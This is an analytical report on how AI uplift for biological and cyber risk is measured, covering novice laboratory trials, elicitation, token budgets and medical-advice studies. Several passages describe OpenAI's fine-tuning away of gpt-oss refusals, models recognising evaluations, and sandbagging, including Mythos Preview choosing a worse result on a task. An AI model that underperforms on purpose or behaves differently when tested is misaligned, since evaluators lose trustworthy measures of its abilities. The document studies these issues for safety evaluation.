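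Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with Anthropic that the new model falls short of the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but he doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it mattered. His worry is reasonable, because if a surrogate has only ever recorded failure, nobody has seen what results it gives when a model is close to success.

Some written tests also reward features of the text that have little to do with danger. On one automated planning task in the June card, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and the older Mythos Preview 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewarded, rather than to reduced capability. By September Anthropic had decided to retire an automated test of DNA design. Its marking scheme could pass designs that would not function and reject some approaches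 that might, so the company doubted that the scores were good evidence of whether the designs would work in a living system.

### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation Active Site in Massachusetts, ran a trial in which participants did laboratory work instead of writing a plan. It ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Each participant had up to 156 hours, nearly ten times as long as the biologists had for writing a protocol. Most of the 153 novices were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological science. On a 30-point scale of laboratory experience, the median score was 4 in the AI arm and 3 in the internet arm.

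Five tasks together modeled the route from a known genetic sequence to a virus: accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The investigators used safe materials and made the tasks biologically unconnected so that the results couldn't be combined into anything dangerous. The main outcome depended on the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

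Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but safety training was their only instruction in how to use it. They had to work out which materials they needed and find them in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before being randomly assigned to an arm. The AI arm could then switch freely among unfiltered models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

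The participants knew whether they had AI, but the people judging their work did not. Each participant used a pseudonym, and two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and mixed those from the two arms before testing. Success depended mostly on instrument readings, such as the share of cells still alive, which leave less room for judgment than marking an essay does. The investigators also registered their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which arm.

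Four of the 77 people in the AI arm completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 in the internet arm.

| Task | AI arm | Internet arm | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
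| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. So few people finished the core sequence that the trial had little power to detect a moderate effect. Its interval is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

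The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from the cell-growing task. The difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance among all participants but was significant among those who attended almost every session. People with AI also succeeded about six days earlier on average and typically needed three attempts, compared with four for the others. But the investigators tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 would be about 19%. The faster progress makes chance a less convincing explanation, but it isn't separate confirmation because it comes from the same people doing the same task.

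### Combining the tasks

Because successes were so rare, Hong and colleagues decided after the fact to combine all five tasks in one statistical model. The model assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related but not identical, so a task with many successes, such as growing cells, helps inform the estimate for a task with few. It also accounts for differences in participants' ability.

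The estimated risk ratio for a typical task of this kind was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model's assumptions, there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The same model gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, although the raw figure in the table is below 1. The two differ because the model also uses data from the other tasks. The raw figure depends on only nine successes, so the pooled estimate is probably the better guide. The estimate for a "typical" task is still a guess based on a sample of five tasks, one of which was pipetting.

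The investigators concluded that average uplift on a single task was likely to be modest, and probably no more than 2.6-fold. That seems right for these novices and the models of mid-2025. But it doesn't limit how much uplift is possible across a complete weapons project, which requires many steps to succeed, including some that the trial didn't test.

### Partial progress

Hong and colleagues also divided the four later tasks into 22 small steps and recorded how far each participant got. A larger share of the AI arm than of the arm without AI reached each step, except the final step of assembling DNA. A statistical model of this progress estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

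This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The 21 steps aren't independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has usually passed the earlier ones. Some early steps also required very little, such as reporting that you had started the task or requesting materials, whether or not they were the right ones. People with AI made their first request for DNA-assembly materials sooner than the internet arm, but they requested the correct materials at a similar rate, so the benefit appeared only when incorrect requests were counted too.

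An intermediate result isn't necessarily a step on the way to the final one, as the virus production task shows. The investigators had defined a milestone for each task, an easier result meant to show partial progress. In virus production, 13.0% of the AI arm and 13.2% of the internet arm reached the milestone. Yet 18.2% of the AI arm achieved full success, so some people must have passed the final test without passing the supposedly easier one. The two tests measured different properties of the sample, and the investigators had lowered the threshold for full success after the study, though before they knew who was in which arm. The milestone showed no difference between the arms, while the final result showed a possible advantage for AI. With numbers this small, that disagreement could be due to chance.

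Partial progress matters because a person who gets most of the way in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, and an attacker can keep working after a trial would have ended. The results for intermediate steps therefore suggest that a longer trial might have found more uplift. They don't show how much more, since the remaining steps could be the ones where AI is least useful.

### What the participants thought

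Between weeks two and eight of the trial, people in the AI arm became less confident that the models were helping them, while people in the internet arm became more confident that AI would have helped them. The two arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration throughout, so Hong and colleagues think the loss of confidence reflected the limits of the models rather than the general difficulty of the work.

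The participants made a reasonable effort to use AI. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded images for a model to analyze. People who used the models more heavily did not succeed significantly more often at growing cells. The participants' exchanges with the models are a separate subject, which includes the later reanalysis of their transcripts and a study of novices answering benchmark questions.

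In an exit survey about which resources had been helpful, participants in both arms named YouTube most often, ahead of any individual AI model. The investigators suggest that videos teach some physical skills better than text does, such as keeping cells free of contamination or recognising healthy ones by eye. That is plausible, but the comparison is slightly unfair to AI because it counts each model separately, so people who liked AI could have split their votes among several products.

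In the laboratory trial, the participants with the most confidence in AI by the end were those who hadn't had access to it. These opinions are a reason for caution about Anthropic's written exercises, where most participants said they couldn't have managed without the model. Their sense of having been helped is another surrogate outcome.

### Why paper and bench may disagree

The written and laboratory trials differed in more than the task, and those other differences could explain much of the contrast in their results. Comparing the trials therefore does not establish that AI helps people write plans but not carry them out. The protocol writers had doctoral-level training, while the laboratory participants were novices. Mythos Preview came out eight months after the laboratory trial ended. The control arm had 6 people in the written trial and 76 in the laboratory trial.

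A common explanation for the gap between written plans and laboratory work is tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and can't easily put into words. The laboratory results don't fit this explanation neatly. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard for beginners because it depends on such skills, but more than half of the internet arm managed it, and it was the task where AI appeared to help most. Assembling DNA depends much more on choosing the right sequences and ingredients, which a model could supply in writing. Yet the AI arm did slightly worse than the internet arm on that task, and the models often gave wrong answers. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in the advice itself, which a grader could in principle have found by reading it.

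A better test would measure both outcomes in the same participants. Each participant would write a plan, which blinded graders would mark, and then spend several weeks trying to carry it out with harmless materials. If plans with fewer critical failures led to more successes in the laboratory, and if the AI arm's advantage in planning predicted its advantage in the laboratory, developers could rely on the much cheaper written trials with some confidence. Without such a study, a good written result is evidence that a model can supply useful information, but only weak evidence about what its users could make.

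Laboratory work is also a surrogate outcome. Participants in the Active Site trial didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they completed tasks separately rather than as one continuous process. Some tasks, especially assembling DNA, were simpler than their real-world equivalents. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the successful participants could have carried out a whole project by themselves. They also don't regard the trial as an estimate of worst-case risk.

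### Scoring the trial on PRECIS-2

The nine PRECIS-2 domains help show how the Active Site trial resembled real life and how it differed. Scoring them requires a comparison with ordinary use, which here most obviously means a novice working alone with publicly available AI products. The scores below, from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic), are one interpretation of the published design, and another scorer could reasonably change several of them by a point.

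| Domain | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 3 | Almost any adult novice could join, but only if free for eight weeks of daily sessions |
| Recruitment | 1 | Advertisements, hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study |
| Setting | 1 | One supplied laboratory, with messaging and email blocked |
| Organisation | 2 | Equipment, materials, an AI course and models without safety classifiers, but no technical teaching |
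| Flexibility of delivery | 4 | Free choice among three companies' models, with no set prompts, though only during sessions |
| Flexibility of adherence | 4 | Participants decided how much to use AI, though software recorded what they did |
| Follow-up | 1 | Attendance records, activity logs, surveys and repeated tests of samples |
| Primary outcome | 3 | Finished physical work, but on separate and harmless tasks |
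| Primary analysis | 5 | Everyone counted in the arm they were assigned to (intention to treat) |

The total of 24 is near the middle of the range, but the trial controlled the place and resources very tightly and what people did with them fairly loosely.

The strict choices affect the measured uplift in different ways. Switching off the safety classifiers helped only the AI arm, so it could have raised the uplift above what the public product would give. Blocking email and messaging deprived both arms of human advice. That probably raised the measured uplift too, because a knowledgeable friend could have replaced some of the model's help. The effect of supplying the laboratory is harder to guess. It made success easier for everyone, but it also removed the work of finding equipment and materials, where AI might have made a large difference or none.

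Participants could use AI as badly or as rarely as they liked, which probably lowered the uplift compared with what trained and closely supervised users would have achieved. The organisers gave no instructions, which made the tasks more like those of someone working alone. This gave the models more opportunity to be useful, because the AI arm would have had less to ask about with good protocols in hand.

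Many of the choices in this trial improved either control or realism without reducing the other, though people often treat the two as opposites. Random assignment and blinded testing of samples made the comparison more trustworthy without making the bench work less realistic. Leaving out the instructions made the work more realistic and kept the two arms just as comparable. Blocking email did involve a trade-off, because it protected the control arm by taking away something that almost everyone has.

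A future trial could therefore be more realistic in some ways while keeping its controls. Participants could plan and order their own harmless materials from a fixed budget, or combine the tasks into a single process, with the same random assignment and blinded assessment. Letting them work at home would make a clean comparison much harder because of leakage.

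## How hard the evaluators try to draw out the model's ability

The novices in the Active Site trial had taken only a short course in using AI models. A team of engineers could connect the same models to specialist software, let them run for hours on each problem and report a much higher level of ability. Evaluators call this work elicitation, and differences in how much of it they do are one of the main reasons two tests of the same model can give different results.

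### Capability and performance

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from an old idea in the philosophy of action. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Their full definition requires some set of background conditions (a prompt, tools, settings) under which the model would reliably succeed, if it tried, across many examples of the task.

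"Trying" is a technical term here and doesn't require the model to have intentions. An answer counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change but not when only the wording changes. Suppose a user tells a model to reply "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct, but it would also be 57 for 24 + 34, so it isn't evidence that the model can add.

Performance is what a model does on a particular occasion, and it can fall short of the model's ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery but misjudges one in a badly lit room. He still has the ability, and a model that refuses a question usually still has the ability to answer it. Training a model to refuse mostly changes how often it tries to answer. A perfect filter on its outputs would make the product safe without changing the underlying model's ability.

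A model therefore has a separate score for each set of conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* groups these conditions under "operational context", which includes the form of access, the settings, any tools and the limit on computing. Readers need this information to interpret a score. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, does attach a condition to its claim that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "with the right tools and access", without a person guiding each step.

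Giving every model the same prompt can also make comparisons between them unfair, because a prompt that suits one model can hold another back. Harding and Sharadin would instead look for the conditions under which each model does best.

### The elicitation ladder

Evaluators can spend anywhere from a few seconds to several months trying to draw out a model's ability. The last column below is a judgment about who could plausibly match that effort.

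| Level of effort | What it adds | Who could match it |
|---|---|---|
| One plain prompt | The model's first answer | Any user |
| Skilled prompting | Clear instructions, worked examples, step-by-step reasoning | A practised user |
| Repeated attempts | More chances to succeed | Anyone who can tell a good answer from a bad one |
| Tools and agent software | Web search, running code, keeping track of a long task | A practised user, with software that others wrote |
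| A larger computing budget | Time to explore, notice mistakes and start again | Anyone who can pay |
| Safeguards removed | Answers in place of refusals | The developer and its official testers, or anyone if the model is open-weight |
| Further training on the dangerous domain | New knowledge and skill | A well-funded technical group or a state |

An ordinary user can write a plain prompt, try a few more times and use whatever tools come with the product. A determined group could add better software and a larger budget, and might be able to do some further training of an open-weight model. A state could do everything in the table. It might also be able to train its own model, which would make any one company's release matter less to it.

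In Harding and Sharadin's terms, prompting with worked examples makes the model more likely to attempt the right task, while prompting it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it attempts that task.

Repeated attempts can make success much more likely. If a model succeeds 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, because a model often makes the same mistake every time. The user also has to recognise the success. That's easy when a program either runs or doesn't, but much harder with 20 different laboratory protocols that could each take weeks to test.

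The levels don't form a strict order of difficulty. Buying more computing time takes money but almost no skill. Removing safeguards takes skill, but for an open-weight model someone only has to do it once, because others can then download the altered version.

### The same model with a larger budget

The clearest evidence on elicitation comes from studies that vary how much computing the same model can use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has published several in 2026, mostly on cyberattacks. It measures computing by the total number of tokens the model processes during an attempt.

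AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests it ran with the security company Irregular on models released before and during November 2025. AISI let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens. The newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow, and models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which works out to a little over 5 points per doubling.

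Ordinary people can afford these budgets. The average attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Evaluators pay far more in total because they need many tasks and several attempts at each.

A longer attack gives a model more opportunity to use a large token budget. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, and the operator needed no technical skill to get them. Using a better model made a larger difference. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in a 32-step attack on a corporate network rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On a simulated industrial control system,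 even the newest models completed an average of fewer than 1.5 of the 7 steps.

The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest cyber task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. One recent model managed tasks of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. The same increase raised the estimate for the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

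A low token limit hides the most worrying abilities first, since tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete one of its simulated networks, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could complete it with a larger budget.

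Larger token budgets may not help as much in biology. AISI found gains of about 25% in software engineering when it raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, but none on a set of health questions, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The institute thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. A model that writes a laboratory protocol usually can't test whether the protocol works.

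Evaluators can deal with much of this problem by reporting results at several budgets. If the score stops rising as the budget grows, more computing of the same kind probably won't help. If it's still rising at the largest budget, the final figure underestimates the model's ability by an unknown amount.

### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model further, using its own methods, to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. The company reasoned that testing only the released version would miss this risk. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could train the model further but couldn't build one like it from scratch.

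The evaluators first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would have made the model appear to have no ability in this area.

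The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat the company's earlier o3 model by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. The two models scored about the same on tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the model hadn't reached the company's "High" threshold in biology or cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

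Further training improved hacking much less. The team trained the model on 264 security puzzles, but its score on the professional-level puzzles rose only slightly, and the rise could be due to chance. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints. Supervised training on successful solutions and other ways of sampling answers never added more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

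Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The model had never refused the hacking tests, and browsing helped it make progress on them only 4% of the time. It failed those tests mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The benefit of each level of effort therefore depends on what was limiting the model, and a level that takes more resources can add less than one that takes fewer.

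OpenAI had an interest in finding gpt-oss safe to release, but it compared the model with open-weight competitors that it had not given equivalent training. This worked against that interest because it should have exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, yet the measured addition was still small. The result supports the claim about gpt-oss's marginal risk, but the total risk from open-weight models remains unclear because further training might have improved the competitors too.

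It is also unclear whether the experiment measured the original model's ability. Harding and Sharadin count a model that has had further training as a new model. If a little training produces an ability, that's good evidence that the original model already had it, but heavy training may have created it. An attacker has no reason to care about the distinction, but it matters for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because users may be unable to retrain it.

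### A dose that rises after approval

The comparison with drug trials works less well here, because an AI model can become more capable in use after its release, even if the model itself doesn't change. This happens as people write better software for it and learn how to use it. A drug doesn't get stronger after approval, although doctors sometimes prescribe more than the approved dose.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows how much agent software can raise a model's score. The institute compared the best models running in very basic agent software with the best combinations of model and software from outside developers. The difference peaked in late 2024, when the better software raised the average success rate on a standard software engineering test by almost 40%. For some time, a new model with basic software couldn't match the previous generation with the best software. The gap has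 since narrowed, but AISI can't tell whether agent software now matters less or the test has become too easy to show a difference.

Falling prices have the same effect, since a computing budget that only a company can afford this year may be cheap in two years. The organisers of an AI trial therefore have to guess what resources future users will have, whereas an efficacy trial of a drug can use the dose that patients will take.

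### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can detect signs of a test in the text it receives, such as an artificial task or a question with an obvious marking scheme. Medical researchers often keep patients and doctors from knowing who has which treatment, but they don't have to hide the trial from the drug itself, because a drug can't detect that it is being tested.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means the model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation about 89% of the time. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. The scores also depended on elicitation. Using one fixed set of questions for every model, instead of choosing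 the best set for each, lowered some scores by up to 0.08.

The models in that study were asked directly, so the results don't show how often a model considers whether a prompt is a test without being asked, or how often it acts on that. There is some evidence that models represent the difference internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models examined, a simple statistical classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity.

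A model that recognizes it is being tested could distort the result in either direction. It might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, perhaps because a high score would lead to tighter restrictions. It might also exploit the test to get a score it hasn't earned, or behave badly because it treats the situation as unreal. AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but it had seen no evidence of them doing so spontaneously as of its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025.

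Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Another model graded the transcripts for refusals, deliberate errors and other suspicious behaviour, and a researcher reviewed the 20 that it gave high scores. One showed possible sandbagging. Mythos Preview had found the hidden answers to a prediction task and could have submitted a nearly perfect result, but it chose a worse one. Its written reasoning suggests that it wanted to avoid looking like it had cheated, rather than to seem less capable. In four other cases it found an unfair way to get a high score on the task and declined to use it, sometimes scoring zero as a result. This is commendable, but it also lowers the measured ability.

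None of the 20 came from the 597 biology transcripts, for which Anthropic used a version of the model without trained refusals. This is moderately reassuring, but the researchers reviewed only what the grading model flagged, and neither would have caught sandbagging that left no trace in the transcript.

Sandbagging is also a problem for the definition of capability. A model might add two numbers correctly and then report a total that is one too high. Its answers would depend on the numbers but not the wording, so Harding and Sharadin's simple test would classify them as honest attempts that failed. They accept that researchers can't always tell what a model is doing from its behaviour alone, and may have to examine its internal workings.

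So far, models seem to recognise tests much more often than they act on that recognition. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises two other results from this year. Knecht and colleagues found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. But the same paper notes that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that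 readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on test recognition.

Further training is one partial check on whether a model is holding back, because rewarding it for success on the task makes it harder to keep doing so. Anthropic hadn't trained Mythos Preview this way for its tests of whether the model could evade monitoring, and gave that as one reason for its limited confidence in those tests.

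### Whose ability a maximum measures

A critic could say that a test with maximum elicitation mainly measures the evaluators' skill. The attacker in OpenAI's study had OpenAI's training software and engineers, and Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of the data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. No user resembles this attacker, so the result can't predict what happens when the public gets the model.

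If a very well-equipped team can't get a dangerous result from a model, most people with less skill and money probably can't either, and the finding should remain useful for a while as tools improve. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, which might depend on skills that no likely attacker has. Evaluators would need a trial with realistic users to find out whether it does.

A low score shows a limit only for the methods the team tried. Harding and Sharadin define a model as having a capability if it reliably succeeds under *some* set of conditions, so no number of failures can rule out success under conditions nobody has tried. Wallace and colleagues list several methods they did not try, including larger training datasets and more elaborate agent software. Three months after they published, models appeared that could make use of far larger computing budgets than evaluators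 normally allowed.

Their tests also had no human operator. A person working with the model might do better than the model alone, even after that training. A competent operator could have noticed and corrected some of its failures at hacking, such as abandoning a good approach too early.

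## What is lost between the model's answer and the user's result

A good operator can correct a model's mistakes, but in several studies people with a model have done worse than the same model working alone. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in a post about the Active Site trial that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In the trial that summer, novices with access to o3 and other leading models completed the core laboratory sequence no more often than novices without them. Much of the models' ability to answer questions did not carry over to the novices' laboratory work. Treating the operator and the model as a single system, and following the work through it, helps to show where that ability was lost.

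### The loop between operator and model

The operator asks the model a question, judges the answer, acts on it, sees what happens and asks again. Suppose a man with no mechanical training uses a chatbot to repair an old motorcycle that won't start. He may leave out the year it was made because he doesn't know it matters. The chatbot may name the wrong part. If it lists three possible causes, he may dismiss the right one because someone on a forum disagrees. He may buy the right part and fit it badly. When the engine still won't start, he may not notice that it now makes a different noise, which a mechanic would recognise as progress.

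These losses multiply. If asking, answering, judging and acting each succeed 70% of the time when the earlier steps have succeeded, all four succeed 24% of the time. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's plain-language account, likewise describes the chance of completing all three core laboratory tasks as the product of the chances of completing each.

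Repetition can make up for some of this. If fitting the right part works 40% of the time, five independent tries give a 92% chance of at least one success. Repetition doesn't help people who keep fitting the wrong part, so if half the people in this position start with the wrong part and never question it, only 46% of the whole group will have a working motorcycle after five tries.

Trying again with the chatbot's advice corrects clumsy work, which varies between attempts, but it doesn't correct a wrong plan unless someone suspects the plan. A failed attempt rarely shows which step was at fault. A man who has replaced the wrong engine part will probably tell the chatbot that he fitted the part and the engine still won't start. The chatbot may then suggest better ways to fit it, because the whole conversation is now based on the wrong diagnosis.

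The operator also has to report what he sees to the model. *Measuring skill-based uplift* describes a small 2025 laboratory pilot in which participants in the AI group typed text prompts into a terminal. They had to describe what they saw at the bench in words, which is hard for someone who doesn't know what is normal.

Novices are at a disadvantage at nearly every step, which Hong and colleagues offer as one reason why benchmark scores were so much better than their laboratory results. Experts write benchmark questions in technical terms, and an expert using a model can spot a bad answer and ask a precise follow-up question. A novice may not know that an answer is incomplete or what to ask next.

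### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on work they could do entirely at a computer. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models. They used eight sets of tasks and two groups of participants.

Ten people with mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between using AI models and having only the internet, so each person served as their own control. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience worked on longer coding tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned them either AI models or the internet alone. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for many questions to 13 hours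 for the longest task. People in the AI condition could use several leading models of mid-2025 and compare the models' answers.

Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a three- to fourfold increase. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer with and without model access. The effect is still large, and chance is unlikely to explain it.

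It's less clear how far the result applies to other novices. The group of ten supplied most of the answers, and most of its members were staff whom the researchers paid by the hour. The participants were new to biology, but some had experience testing models or writing prompts.

The table gives average scores from 0 to 1. A dash means that the paper's main text gives no figure.

| Task set | Internet only | Novices with models | Experts | Models alone |
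|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 | 0.411 (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 0.253 | 0.325 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench (research skills) | – | 0.422 | – | 0.605 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | – | 0.278 | – | 0.107 (average), 0.211 (best) |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | – | – |

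Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. That comparison favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI. An expert given the novices' 90 minutes might have done considerably better.

The models alone often scored higher than the novices who were using them, and nearly twice as high on the molecular biology questions. The researchers gave the models a plain prompt with no worked examples, which is close to the lowest level of elicitation, so special preparation can't explain the gap. The choice of model may explain part of it, since the comparison often uses the best model and a novice couldn't know which one that was. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people generally weren't getting the best results the models could give, which seems right.

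The researchers treat the Humanity's Last Exam results as a sign that conversation adds something on open-ended questions, because the novices there beat even the best model. This is weak evidence. A few participants found the questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early. The set had 18 questions with one participant each, so the novices' score of 0.278 corresponds to five right answers and the best model's score to about four.

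Access to models made no significant difference on the long virology task. A plausible explanation is that everyone had received the scientific paper that contained most of what they needed, so the task involved more reading than searching. This suggests that a model adds less when the operator already has a good source. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants, which may also have affected the result.

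### When checking makes the answer worse

Of the participants with models, 83.1% tried to verify what the models told them. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This can happen when people who override a model reject more correct answers than wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers half of a set of questions correctly. A novice rejects 30% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so her judgment is slightly better than chance. Whenever she rejects an answer, she substitutes her own, which is right 10% of the time. She keeps the model's right answers to 35% of the questions and her substitutes add another 3.5%, so she scores 38.5%. That is 28.5 percentage points more than the 10% she would have scored without the model, but 11.5 points less than the 50% she would have scored by copying all its answers.

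This is how a study can find both a large uplift and a large loss. Deferring to the model helps when the model is more reliable than the person overruling it, and does harm when the model is wrong about something that matters. The finding is only an association, since participants chose how much to defer.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to when they should overrule a model. When they said they were 100% confident, people with models were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without models. The models therefore only slightly improved the match between confidence and accuracy.

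Scores in the AI condition rose with repetition on most task sets, while scores for people with only the internet barely changed. Refusals don't seem to have been much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of participants with models did not indicate any difficulty with the safeguards. This figure comes from an analysis of what participants wrote about the tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the models refused.

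### Members of the public and ten medical scenarios

The loss was much larger in a study of medical advice, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read a description of a patient and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also listed the medical conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, and collected 600 responses from each of the four groups.

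When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, which was not given a model, chose the right action about as often as the people using models and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

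The transcripts show roughly where the loss occurred. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, which was already more than 20 percentage points below their rate when given the full scenario. Users then named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had mentioned one.

Much of the early loss came from users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user began with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user added more symptoms later. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, but the models didn't reliably question users in this way. The models also made mistakes. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the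 other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The later loss occurred because users judged the models' suggestions poorly. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The users' final lists had an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Users therefore did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. Two users seem to have relied on how human the model sounded, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident".

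Continuing the conversation sometimes improved the model's answers and sometimes made them worse. Some users without medical training steered a model away from a mistake. In two other cases, the model began with a correct suggestion but added incorrect ones after the user gave more details.

Zhang's novices gained a great deal from AI and Bean's participants gained nothing, although both groups fell short of what models could do alone. Part of the reason is that Bean's participants could do more without AI. Their scenarios involved common conditions, which many people can recognise or look up. Zhang's novices got almost every question wrong without AI, so even poor use of a model could help them. Zhang's novices also had newer models, much more time and a written question that they could give the model almost unchanged.

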